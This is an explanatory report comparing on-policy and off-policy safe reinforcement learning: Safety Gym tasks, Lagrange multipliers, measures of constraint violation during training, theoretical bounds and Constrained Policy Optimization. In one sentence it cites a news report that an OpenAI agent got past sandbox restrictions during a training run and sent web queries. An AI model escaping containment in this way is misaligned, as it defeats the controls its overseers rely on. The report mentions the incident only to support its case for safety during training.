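# Sample efficiency and safety during training in reinforcement learning: on-policy and off-policy methods compared

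## Safe reinforcement learning and the source of its training data

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward while keeping a separately measured cost, such as the number of collisions, under a limit. On-policy methods learn only from experience that the agent has just collected with its current behaviour. Off-policy methods also learn from older experience, or from experience that some other behaviour produced. Because they reuse data, off-policy methods tend to be more sample-efficient, meaning that they need fewer samples (steps of interaction with the environment) to reach a given level of reward within the cost limit. But they also have more trouble keeping to the limit, and most existing work on safe reinforcement learning is on-policy, as Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*,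 and Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, both observe.

### A robot among hazards

Much of the research uses simulated robots that must reach targets without entering danger zones. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of such tasks from OpenAI. In its Goal task, a robot drives across a flat floor to a marked circle, which moves to a new place each time the robot reaches it.

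At every step the robot receives the state, a description of its situation that includes readings from motion sensors and a simulated lidar that detects nearby objects. It then takes an action. The simplest Safety Gym robot has one actuator for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards, so its action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. The environment then returns a reward, with one bonus for moving towards the goal and another for reaching it. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network to increase the reward the policy obtains. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of each episode, which is one complete run of the task, so that the robot cannot memorise a route.

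The floor is scattered with hazards, circles that the robot should stay out of. The robot can drive straight through them, and doing so doesn't change its reward. The only consequence is a second signal, the cost, which is 1 for every step the robot spends inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. A robot that learns from reward alone therefore has no reason to go around a hazard that lies on the shortest way to the goal.

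### The constrained problem

Let J_r(π) stand for the total reward that a policy π earns in an average episode, and J_c(π) for the total cost it incurs. The designer picks a cost limit d, the most cost that an average episode may contain. The formal problem is then

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

This is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Altman set out in 1999 and that Ray and colleagues proposed as the field's standard. In their navigation tasks, Li and colleagues set the limit d to 10. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, so the robot may take an average of ten unsafe steps per episode.

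Because the limit applies to the average cost per episode, a policy that spends thirty steps in hazards in one episode and none in the next two meets a limit of 10 exactly. Designers usually limit this average, but they can instead set a stricter limit on the probability that an episode's cost passes some threshold, on the expected cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, or on the expected cost in every state.

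Papers also differ in how they add up the cost. Ray and colleagues sum it over the episode. Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues use a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which gives later events less weight. If a robot spends every hundredth step of a 1,000-step episode in a hazard, its plain total is 10, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted total is about 1. A limit of 10 would therefore be roughly ten times as lenient on the discounted sum as on the plain sum.

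Ray and colleagues argue for keeping cost separate from reward, rather than subtracting a penalty for each hazard step, because nobody can work out the right penalty from the desired level of safety before running the algorithm. In an invented example, a robot earns 1 point per goal. Driving straight at each goal yields 20 goals and 60 hazard steps per episode, while taking detours yields 15 goals and 5 hazard steps. With a penalty of w per hazard step, the direct route scores 20 − 60w and the detour 15 − 5w. If w is below about 0.09, the robot does best by driving through the hazards. If w is above 3, both scores are negative and it does best by standing still. Only a penalty between these two values favors the detour, and the values depend on figures that the designer learns only by training. If the designer instead sets a limit of d = 10 hazard steps per episode, the detour earns the most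 reward of the behaviors allowed.

They also object that a fixed penalty, even one that eventually produces a safe policy, does not account for a requirement to be safe during training. Most safety requirements also have a saturation point, which a penalty lacks. Once the robot is under its limit, reducing cost further makes it no safer in any way that matters, so the robot may as well use the slack to gain more reward.

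Critics reply that the designer still has to write the cost function and can get it wrong as easily as the reward function, so constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. Ray and colleagues agree that cost functions need specifying, but answer that techniques for learning reward functions from human judgements can also learn cost functions. They also conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building. This is a reasonable guess, but their experiments do not test it. The cost signal for the robot's hazards is correct by construction, so results on such tasks show how well an agent obeys a limit, but not whether the limit was the right one.

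### The Lagrange multiplier

The most common way to solve the constrained problem turns it back into a penalty, but one that adjusts itself during training. The weight on cost is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the training objective becomes

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The algorithm alternates between two moves. It improves the policy against this objective with λ fixed, and then it changes λ in proportion to the violation:

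new λ = λ + η(J_c − d), or 0 if that comes out negative,

where η is a small step size. When cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and hazards become more expensive. When cost is below the limit, λ falls.

Take the two routes again, with d = 10, η = 0.001 and λ starting at 0. To keep the sums short, let the policy switch at once to whichever route scores better. (The term λd adds the same amount to both scores, so the comparison can leave it out.)

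| Update | λ | Direct route, 20 − 60λ | Detour, 15 − 5λ | Route taken | Cost | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20.00 | 15.00 | direct | 60 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 17.00 | 14.75 | direct | 60 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 14.00 | 14.50 | detour | 5 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.095 | 14.30 | 14.53 | detour | 5 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.090 | 14.60 | 14.55 | direct | 60 | 0.140 |

In the first row the violation is 60 − 10 = 50, so the new multiplier λ is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05. After two such steps λ is large enough to make the detour worthwhile, and the designer did not have to guess its value. The last rows show a weakness. Because the detour costs less than the limit allows, λ falls until the direct route wins again. From then on, ten updates on the detour alternate with one through the hazards. The average cost over each cycle is exactly 10, but one policy in eleven has a cost six times the limit, and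 a researcher who stops training at that update keeps that policy.

A real network shifts gradually among many routes, so its swings look less abrupt, but Liu and colleagues describe the same mechanism in practice. Once the policy satisfies the limit, the multiplier falls, the reward term dominates, and the policy may exceed the limit again. They offer this as one of two possible reasons why the method oscillates near the boundary. The other is that the networks that predict reward were trained mostly on unsafe or borderline behaviour and can be unreliable once the policy becomes safe.

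### On-policy and off-policy learning

To update λ, the algorithm needs a figure for J_c, and the two families obtain it differently.

An on-policy method runs the robot for a batch of episodes with its current policy, counts the hazard steps and takes the average. It uses the same batch to improve the policy, then discards the batch because the improved policy would have driven the robot differently. On-policy methods therefore need many samples. The two standard on-policy algorithms are Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which keeps each update close to the current policy, and the later Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Ray and colleagues combined each with a Lagrange multiplier.

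Off-policy methods store past data and reuse it. The usual example is Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), and SAC-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier. After each step, the algorithm stores the state, action, reward, cost and next state in a replay buffer. Each learning update uses a random sample of these records, some perhaps from much earlier in training. Old records are still useful because they describe how the environment responded to an action, and that response doesn't depend on which policy chose the action.

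A single record covers only one step, so the algorithm estimates the rest of the episode with critics, networks that predict future reward or future cost from a state and an action. The cost critic, Q_c, learns by comparing its prediction with a slightly better-informed one. Suppose a record shows the robot just outside a hazard, driving forwards, with cost 0 and a next state inside the circle. The current policy chooses an action for that next state, and the critic predicts a future cost of 4 for the pair. With γ = 0.99, the target for the original state and action is 0 + 0.99 × 4 = 3.96, and the update moves the critic's prediction towards it. Over many records, the predicted cost of the hazard spreads backwards to the states that lead into it. A reward critic, Q_r, learns in the same way. The policy then shifts towards actions with a high value of Q_r − λQ_c. In Liu and colleagues' formulation,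 the multiplier λ also depends on the critic's prediction, whereas an on-policy method would count hazard steps.

An error in the cost critic directly affects the multiplier λ. If the critic underestimates future cost, λ can fall while the robot is still over its limit. According to Li and colleagues, this underestimation often causes off-policy methods to learn unsafe policies.

Reusing data also separates two roles that one policy fills in on-policy learning: the behaviour policy, which collects the data, and the target policy, which the algorithm learns and its users will deploy. In off-policy learning, the buffer holds data from many past behaviour policies, and the designer may even choose a more exploratory policy for collecting data than for deployment, to try to find good routes sooner. This freedom helps make off-policy methods sample-efficient, but the basic scheme does not keep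 the behaviour policy within the cost limit, so a robot that explores only for reward may enter hazards often.

Li and colleagues go too far when they write that on-policy methods "naturally" satisfy the limit in both data collection and testing. An untrained on-policy robot runs into hazards like any other, and in the table above the multiplier changed only after the violations had happened. But because the same policy is used for data collection and testing, the cost that the robot incurs in its latest batch is a fair estimate of what it would incur if training stopped there.

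### Samples, harm and the finished policy

Asking whether a method is safe and efficient means asking three separate questions: how many samples training needs, how much harm occurs while the agent collects them, and how safe the finished policy is.

Sample efficiency alone does not determine how safe a method is during training. Li and colleagues write that sample efficiency "directly determines the cost of data collection". That holds for time and equipment, but it holds for harm only if the methods have equally many unsafe events per sample. Suppose an on-policy run takes ten million samples with the robot inside a hazard 1 per cent of the time, and an off-policy run takes one million samples with the robot inside a hazard 20 per cent of the time. The on-policy run contains 100,000 unsafe steps and the off-policy run contains 200,000, so the off-policy method does twice the harm with a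 tenth of the samples.

Neither figure is enough to predict how the finished policy will behave. A robot can learn to avoid hazards perfectly by driving into them thousands of times during training. Li and colleagues report that ORAC, an off-policy method published by McCarthy and colleagues in 2025, produces policies that are robustly safe in tests but places no limit on cost during data collection. Because a policy's safety after training can differ from its safety during training, Ray and colleagues recorded the reward and the cost per episode separately from the cost rate, which averages cost over every step of training.

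Safety during training hardly matters for its own sake in a simulator, where a collision only adds to a count, but it does matter when the agent learns in the real world. Ray and colleagues expected in 2019 that training would move there because simulators capture some things poorly, especially human behaviour. Their examples were robots that could injure people and systems that could damage a power grid. Li and colleagues add driving in mixed traffic and giving healthcare advice. In such settings, the people nearby bear the consequences of every exploratory mistake, and a safe final policy does not undo an injury that happened during training. Closed training environments can also fail to contain an agent. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*, OpenAI stopped a training run in September 2026 after an agent got past restrictions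 meant to keep it off the internet.

The experiments behind these arguments nevertheless took place in simulation. Safety Gym runs on a physics engine, and Li and colleagues tested their driving agent on a simulated road. Their counts of unsafe events stand in for harm that a real robot or car might do, and how informative those counts are depends on how an unsafe event is defined.

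## How constraint violations during training are counted

### Unsafe steps in Safety Gym

Safety Gym counts harm in unsafe steps, each with a cost of 1. Ray and colleagues built eighteen environments with these costs by combining three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. Nine more environments contain nothing unsafe and let researchers check whether an algorithm can do the task at all.

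Point is the simple robot of the previous section. Car has two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely, so it must coordinate both driven wheels even to go straight. Doggo has four legs, each with two controls at the hip and one at the knee, and it has to learn to walk before it can do anything else. The tasks besides Goal are Button, in which the robot presses whichever of several buttons the simulator highlights, and Push, in which it moves a box into a marked circle.

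Besides hazards, the robot must avoid vases (small blocks that it should not touch or move), pillars (rigid obstacles that, unlike hazards, physically block the way), gremlins (moving objects) and, in the Button task, the wrong buttons.

In their experiments, Ray and colleagues merged all these sources into one signal. A robot that stands in a hazard while pushing a vase incurs a cost of 1 for that step, the same as a robot that only touches the hazard's edge. A robot that stays in a hazard for fifty steps incurs a cost of 50, and so does a robot that hits fifty vases, each for one step. The count is therefore closer to time spent in unsafe conditions than to a number of accidents, and it does not measure how bad each event was.

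### Cost rate

Before Safety Gym, researchers had no agreed way to compare the safety of two training runs. Some plotted cost over time and preferred the method whose curve had fewer or smaller spikes. Others counted every entry into an unsafe state. Ray and colleagues sided with counting, and they wanted the count to cover everything the agent actually did in training, not only its behaviour in separate test episodes. They recommended three measures: the average reward per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate,

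ρ_c = (sum of all costs during training) ÷ (number of samples).

If every episode lasts T steps, the average cost per training episode is within the limit d exactly when ρ_c × T ≤ d. Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, so their target rate was 25 ÷ 1,000 = 0.025.

They called the choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial" but preferred it to two alternatives. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events per step, which makes it easier to interpret than total cost, and it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They also preferred it to a sum of the cost above the limit, because equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk, whether or not they exceed a threshold. For example, if one run has 25 unsafe steps in every episode, which is within the limit, and another has none, both have zero cost above the limit even though the first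 has caused far more harm.

That last reason is hard to reconcile with their argument for using limits, which was that reducing cost below the limit makes a system no safer in any way that matters. If that were true, the run with 25 unsafe steps per episode would be as good as the run with none. The two positions are consistent only if the limit is the cost people will tolerate from a trained policy, while the cost rate measures the cost incurred in training it.

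Ray and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses of the cost rate. A run whose cost fluctuates widely can have the same cost rate as a run whose cost is steady, although the unstable run is clearly worse. When two runs differ greatly in length, the longer one can "average away" a dangerous start.

The difference in length matters a great deal when comparing on-policy and off-policy methods, because the main advantage of off-policy methods is that they need shorter runs. Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps. A run of that length that exactly meets the target cost rate of 0.025 contains 250,000 unsafe steps. A run of 1 million steps with a cost rate of 0.05 has twice the target rate but only 50,000 unsafe steps. Ranking the two runs by cost rate therefore favors the one with five times as many unsafe steps. For Doggo, which trained for 100 million steps, a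 run that met the target could contain 2.5 million unsafe steps.

Their rule for ranking agents partly avoids the problem. It ranks every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, and then compares cost rate and reward only between agents trained for the same number of steps. When training lengths are equal, cost rate and total cost rank agents in the same order. The rule does not cover cases where one method reaches the same reward with a tenth of the samples, which is the usual claim for off-policy methods.

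Ray and colleagues expected reused data to help with safety. They pointed out that a method without a replay buffer has to keep experiencing unsafe events to keep learning about them, whereas an agent with a buffer can learn from one recorded collision many times. They did not test this, since all the algorithms in their experiments were on-policy.

### Violations that cancel

Theorists count violations differently. They usually work with regret, the total amount by which a learner falls short of some standard over the whole of its training. For cost, the standard is the limit. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguished two ways of adding up the shortfall. If the agent uses policy π_k in episode k, and there are K episodes, then

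signed violation = Σ (J_c(π_k) − d), summed over k = 1 to K,

positive violation = Σ max(0, J_c(π_k) − d), over the same episodes.

An episode below the limit contributes a negative amount to the signed sum, offsetting an episode above the limit, but contributes zero to the positive sum.

An agent's policies might alternate between episode costs of 50 and 0, with a limit of 25. Each unsafe episode adds 25 to the signed sum and each safe one subtracts 25, so after 1,000 episodes the signed violation is 0. The positive violation is 500 × 25 = 12,500. Like the signed sum, the cost rate hides these violations, because 25,000 unsafe steps in a million equals the target of 0.025.

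Lagrangian methods can produce this pattern. With a cost limit of 10, the multiplier in the previous section's worked example settled into a cycle in which ten updates had a cost of 5 and one had a cost of 60. Over a cycle, the signed violations sum to 10 × (−5) + 50 = 0, while the positive violations sum to 50.

Whether it makes sense to let periods below the limit cancel out violations depends on the harm. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) mentions wireless sensor networks with a limit on average power consumption. A sensor that uses little power today can use more tomorrow and still stay within that limit. But a day of driving without a collision does not make a collision the next day acceptable.

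Even in the positive sum, a policy's low-cost episodes can offset its high-cost ones, because both definitions use the policy's expected cost rather than the cost of each episode. A policy that incurs a cost of either 50 or 0 in each episode, with equal probability, has an expected cost of 25, which is the permitted limit. It therefore adds nothing to either sum, although half of its episodes incur twice that limit.

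### Guarantees on violation during learning

Efroni and colleagues proved upper bounds on both kinds of violation for problems with a finite number of states and actions. Their strongest results are for OptCMDP, an algorithm that must learn both the costs and how the environment responds to actions.

Before each episode, OptCMDP estimates the costs and transition probabilities from the averages so far. It places a confidence interval around each estimate, and the interval narrows as the agent visits the corresponding state and action more often. It then takes the lowest cost in each interval and the most favourable transition probabilities, and finds the best policy that would satisfy the limit if those values were true. It runs that policy for one episode and updates the averages.

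Assuming the lowest plausible cost keeps the best policy, with high probability, among those that appear to satisfy the limit, so the agent is unlikely to rule it out by mistake. The assumption also leads to violations early in training, because the agent treats unfamiliar states as harmless until it has visited them. Each violation supplies data that makes the same mistake less likely.

With high probability, the positive violation of OptCMDP after K episodes is at most of order

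√(S𝒩H⁴K),

where S is the number of states, H is the number of steps in an episode, and 𝒩 counts the transitions that can occur. (The bound omits logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with K.) What matters here is the √K. If an agent trains for four times as many episodes, the bound on its total violation doubles, so the bound on the average violation per episode halves. The average tends to zero, and yet the total may keep growing for as long as training lasts.

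Efroni and colleagues also analysed two algorithms that use Lagrange multipliers, for which they could bound only the signed violation. They attributed this limit to known results on the convergence of the underlying optimisation method, not just to their own proof, and left open whether anyone could prove a stronger bound. They noted that nobody had previously analysed the regret of the Lagrangian approach, although many practical algorithms rely on it.

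The stronger guarantee requires more computation. Before every episode, OptCMDP must solve a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, with about S²HA variables, where A is the number of actions. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is a billion variables. A variant, OptCMDP-bonus, reduces this to about SAH, or a million, but its bound has a much larger constant term. The Lagrangian algorithms instead solve ordinary reinforcement learning problems, which takes far less computation.

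OptCMDP needs a finite list of states, so it can't be used on a Safety Gym robot, whose sensor readings are continuous. The methods that do run on such robots, including PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian, belong to the Lagrangian family. Even the signed bound doesn't strictly apply to them, because it holds for finite tables and not for neural networks. But the guarantee for tabular Lagrangian methods permits oscillation, and researchers do see oscillation in practice, which reusing old data neither causes nor fixes.

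Later researchers have tried to strengthen the guarantees. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) reports that Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff extended bounds on positive violation in 2024 to problems with a linear structure, where the number of states may be large. Other groups lowered the violation by giving the agent more knowledge at the start. Tao Liu and colleagues (2021) and Bura and colleagues (2022) assumed that the agent has a safe policy and knows that policy's true cost. Others assumed a known safe action in every state, or cost functions regular enough for the agent to extrapolate from the states it has visited.

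A safe starting policy is more useful the further its cost is below the limit. Bura and colleagues' bound on lost reward is inversely proportional to d − c⁰, where d is the limit and c⁰ is the starting policy's cost. If the limit is 25, a starting policy with a cost of 24 leaves a gap of 1, while one with no cost leaves a gap of 25, so the bound is 25 times as large for the first policy.

In an older approach, conservative exploration, the agent runs a safe policy until it has accumulated enough good performance to offset possible losses from exploration, and then takes exploratory actions. Efroni and colleagues acknowledged the approach's strong guarantees but judged it too cautious to perform well in practice. For a robot, any of these assumptions means that an engineer must first supply much of what the robot was supposed to learn.

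### The price of strict compliance

Sample complexity is the number of samples an algorithm needs before it can return a good enough policy. Vaswani and colleagues calculated it for two versions of the constrained problem. In both, the returned policy must come within ε of the best reward that any policy can earn under the limit. Under relaxed feasibility it may also exceed the cost limit by up to ε. Under strict feasibility it may not exceed the limit at all. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of samples is of order

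SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) for relaxed feasibility,

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility,

where γ is the discount factor. The new symbol ζ, the Slater constant, is the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest possible policy. If a robot can avoid all cost by standing still, ζ equals the limit.

The relaxed figure matches the best possible figure for reinforcement learning with no constraint, so a limit adds essentially no samples if the designer tolerates small violations. Requiring strict compliance multiplies the number of samples by 1/((1 − γ)ζ)². With γ = 0.99, that is a factor of 100 when ζ = 10 and 10,000 when ζ = 1. Vaswani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so on some problems no algorithm can avoid this increase.

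In Liu, Li and Yang's proof for episodes of fixed length H, the algorithm makes sure that the returned policy satisfies the limit d by training against a tighter limit, d − Δ. The safety margin Δ reduces the reward by at most HΔ/ζ per episode. To keep that loss below ε/2, the margin can be no larger than ζε/(2H).

Errors in the agent's model of the environment add up to a violation of order √(SAH³K) over K episodes. The margin offsets this by Δ per episode, or KΔ in total. The offset exceeds the violation once K exceeds roughly SAH³/Δ², and substituting the value of Δ gives 4SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²). (The full proof has a further term for imperfect optimisation, which extra computation can make small.) Aside from the constant, this is the paper's bound for strict feasibility. A small ζ forces a small margin, which takes many episodes to offset the violations.

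Offsetting violations in this way is the cancelling described above. Liu, Li and Yang use "zero violation" to describe the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. This policy is a mixture that picks one of the K training policies at random for each episode, so its expected cost is the average of theirs. If an agent alternated between costs of 50 and 0 during training, the mixture would have an expected cost of 25 and would not violate a limit of 25.

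Neither set of results bounds the harm done during learning. In Vaswani and colleagues' case, learning does no harm because it takes place in a simulator. They assume the simulator returns a possible next state for any state and action the algorithm chooses, so the agent never has to reach a state by acting. Their algorithm queries every combination of state and action the same number of times, so it samples driving deeper into a hazard as often as driving away from one. On a real robot, this would mean visiting every dangerous situation repeatedly.

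Liu, Li and Yang studied learning without a simulator. Their agent learns online from whole episodes that begin at a starting state, so it can reach other states only through its own actions. Their algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility, and they concluded that learning online is as easy as learning with a simulator that can be queried at any state. The lower bound for learning with a simulator also applies online. A simulator can generate online episodes, so an online algorithm that beat the bound would also beat it with a simulator, which is impossible.

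The Safety Gym settings are H = 1,000 and d = 25. If standing still incurs zero constraint cost, then ζ = 25, and the strict bound is H²/ζ² = 1,600 times the relaxed one. The theorem does not cover robots with continuous sensors, so this ratio is not a prediction, but it suggests why practitioners seldom require strict compliance.

Two other papers extend the work on the relaxed and strict settings. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) covers problems with linear structure, again with a simulator, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward.

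### Long violations and short ones

All the measures so far treat unsafe steps as interchangeable. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argued that a long unbroken violation is more dangerous than several brief ones. Their example has two paths around a forbidden zone. The agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the zone's centre, and each step inside the zone has a cost of 1. The two paths have similar total costs, but one has 8 unsafe steps in a row and the other never has more than 3.

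They also preferred the path with short runs because an agent that keeps crossing the edge of the zone collects data on both sides, which helps its networks learn where the edge is. An agent that wanders deep inside the zone accumulates a lot of cost but little information.

Eckel and colleagues use a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode. They then take the largest value in each batch of episodes and average these over a period of training. An EMCC of 0.2 means that, on average, the worst run in a batch lasted a fifth of its episode. They calculate EMCC separately for the first, middle and last third of training because exploration changes as the agent learns.

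They tested two on-policy algorithms, TRPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), and three off-policy variants of Soft Actor-Critic: SAC-Lagrangian, SAC-LB and WCSAC. SAC-LB replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a smooth barrier near the limit, and WCSAC constrains the expected cost of the worst episodes instead of the average cost. The tasks were four versions of their own forbidden-zone task, Circle2D, and three from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Each result is an average of three training runs.

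The table gives the paper's figures for two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, a hopping robot with a speed limit and the Point robot among hazards. Each figure is the average of only the highest tenth of the batch values.

| Algorithm | Data | Hopper: EMCC by thirds | Hopper: cost rate | Point: EMCC by thirds | Point: cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | on-policy | 0.85, 0.46, 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.39 | 0.05 |
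| CPO | on-policy | 0.79, 0.31, 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.20, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.01 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | off-policy | 0.61, 0.94, 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.11, 0.07, 0.10 | 0.06 |
| SAC-LB | off-policy | 0.76, 0.84, 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.11, 0.07, 0.12 | 0.06 |
| WCSAC | off-policy | 0.69, 0.42, 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.47, 0.48, 0.34 | 0.16 |

Eckel and colleagues reported that EMCC consistently falls during training for on-policy algorithms, but follows no clear trend for off-policy algorithms and sometimes rises towards the end. The hopper results show this clearly. By the last third of training, the worst violations of SAC-Lagrangian lasted almost the entire episode, while those of CPO had shrunk to less than a fifth of it.

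However, "consistently" is too strong. On the Point task, TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC rises from 0.34 to 0.39 and CPO's hardly changes, and both are much higher than those of SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-LB throughout training. On the easiest version of Circle2D, both on-policy algorithms end with a slightly higher EMCC than they began with.

Comparing the levels between algorithms is risky because their batches differ in size. The on-policy algorithms collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch and the off-policy algorithms collected one, and the worst of ten episodes tends to be worse than a single episode. If the episodes in a batch are independent, the highest tenth of ten-episode maxima reflects roughly the worst 1 per cent of episodes, whereas with one episode per batch it reflects the worst 10 per cent. The method is therefore biased against on-policy algorithms. This bias makes their advantage on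 the hopper more convincing, but it may explain some of their disadvantage on the Point task. The trend within a single algorithm is unaffected because its batch size stays the same.

Eckel and colleagues' best evidence that EMCC adds information beyond the cost rate comes from the hardest Circle2D task. CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11 there, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. Both algorithms spent the same share of their steps in the forbidden zone, but WCSAC stayed there for much longer stretches. In tests after training, WCSAC's policy was safer, with an average cost of 0.01, while CPO's averaged 8.28, above the limit of 5.

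A low EMCC can also be a bad sign. On the three harder versions of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest values in the last third of training, between 0.18 and 0.22, because its agent exceeded the cost limit by taking the shortest route, straight through the zone. Its final policy had a cost of about 9 per episode, and 9 consecutive steps out of 50 give an EMCC of 0.18. Eckel and colleagues advised reading EMCC together with the curve of cost per episode. A low, steady EMCC alongside a cost that stays above the limit means the agent has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy.

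On another task, in which the Point robot drives in a circle, they describe SAC-Lagrangian as the safer explorer because its EMCC was lower than that of TRPO-Lagrangian in every third. However, its cost rate was 0.33, compared with 0.17 for TRPO-Lagrangian, or about 3.3 million unsafe steps against 1.7 million over 10 million steps. Whether having fewer long violations justifies twice as many unsafe steps depends on what the steps represent. Duration matters most if the danger is an overheating motor, whereas a single step is enough to cause the harm if the danger is hitting a pedestrian.

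Dividing by episode length has a similar drawback. Eckel and colleagues did this because hopper episodes can end early, and an agent that soon falls over has a low cost per episode without having behaved safely. With this measure, however, 9 unsafe steps in a row in a 10-step episode score 0.9, while 90 in a row in a 1,000-step episode score 0.09.

### The measures compared

The values in the table are for the run described earlier, which has 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Its policies alternate between costs of 50 and 0, and the cost limit is 25.

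| Measure | What it adds up | Value for the alternating run | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode | Unsafe steps in an average episode of the current policy | 50 or 0, depending on when training stops | All harm earlier in training |
| Total cost | All unsafe steps in training | 25,000 | The length of the run, and whether any policy broke the limit |
| Cost rate | All unsafe steps, divided by the number of samples | 0.025, exactly on target | The total harm when runs differ in length, and swings between safe and unsafe policies |
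| Signed violation | Expected cost minus the limit, over all episodes | 0 | Every violation that a safer episode offsets |
| Positive violation | Expected cost above the limit, over all episodes | 12,500 | All cost below the limit, and bad episodes under a policy that complies on average |
| EMCC | The longest unbroken violation in each batch, as a share of the episode | At most 0.05 | The number of unsafe steps, and harm that takes only a moment |

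## Learning from fresh data only: Constrained Policy Optimization and the Safety Gym baselines

An on-policy method estimates its average cost from its latest batch of episodes, and this estimate is unbiased but noisy. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, the average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 5.5, more than a fifth of the Safety Gym limit of 25. Halving that error requires four times as many episodes.

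An algorithm can also use fresh data to estimate whether a small change to the policy would break the limit, and reject the change before the robot acts on it. A small change leaves the robot in mostly the same situations as before, so the latest batch is still a fair guide to what the changed policy would do. The basic Lagrange multiplier method does not check changes in advance, because the multiplier rises only after a violation.

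### Checking a step in advance

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) builds an algorithm of the same name (CPO) around this check. It presents CPO as the first general-purpose method that trains neural networks under a cost limit and guarantees near-compliance at every update.

Ideally, each update would pick the policy with the highest reward among those close to the current policy π_k and within the cost limit. But the cost of a policy is unknown until the robot runs it, and estimating it from another policy's data is a difficult off-policy problem. CPO instead replaces the true cost with a surrogate that it can calculate from the current batch.

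The surrogate depends on the cost advantage of an action. This is the extra future cost to expect if the robot takes that action once and then returns to its current policy. Turning towards a hazard has a positive cost advantage and turning away has a negative one. During training the policy chooses actions partly at random, so a changed policy makes some of the recorded actions more likely and others less likely. CPO reweights the recorded advantages to match the candidate policy π and averages them. Its prediction for the candidate's cost is

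J_c(π_k) + Ā_c(π) / (1 − γ),

where Ā_c(π) is the reweighted average and γ is the discount factor. Dividing by 1 − γ converts an average per step into a discounted total.

Suppose the current policy has a discounted cost of 8, the limit is 10 and γ is 0.99. A candidate with an average cost advantage of 0.01 has a predicted cost of 8 + 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 9, so it passes. If the average were 0.03, the predicted cost would be 11 and CPO would reject the candidate.

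The prediction accounts for the candidate's different actions but not for the different places where those actions lead. If the candidate turns left more often, it will reach parts of the floor that the batch hardly covers. CPO therefore considers only candidates inside a trust region, where the average KL divergence from the current policy is at most a step size δ. (KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.)

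For a network with thousands of parameters, even this problem is too large to solve exactly. CPO approximates the reward and the cost with linear functions and the KL divergence with a quadratic, then solves the simpler problem. The solution includes a multiplier on cost, which CPO calculates from scratch at each update. CPO then shortens the step until the batch estimates satisfy the limit. If no policy in the trust region appears to satisfy it, CPO ignores reward and takes a step intended only to reduce cost.

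### What the guarantee permits

Let ε be the largest expected cost advantage, ignoring its sign, of the new policy's actions in any single state. Achiam and colleagues proved that the true cost of the new policy exceeds the prediction by at most

2γεD / (1 − γ)²,

where D is the average total variation distance between the old and new policies, another measure of how much their action probabilities differ. By a standard inequality, D is at most √(δ/2) inside the trust region. The predicted cost is no higher than d, so

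J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because errors add up over the episode, and the other because every changed action also changes the states that follow.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400, times ε. If an unsafe step costs 1, the highest possible discounted cost is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, for a robot that never leaves a hazard. With a limit of 10, the bound is therefore below this maximum only when ε is below about 0.064. An ε of 1 means that in some state the new policy's actions lead to one more unsafe step, after discounting, than the old policy's would. The bound then allows a cost of 1,410, about fourteen times the maximum. The trust region does little to keep ε small, because it restricts the average change in the policy, while ε depends on the single worst state, which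 the robot may hardly ever visit.

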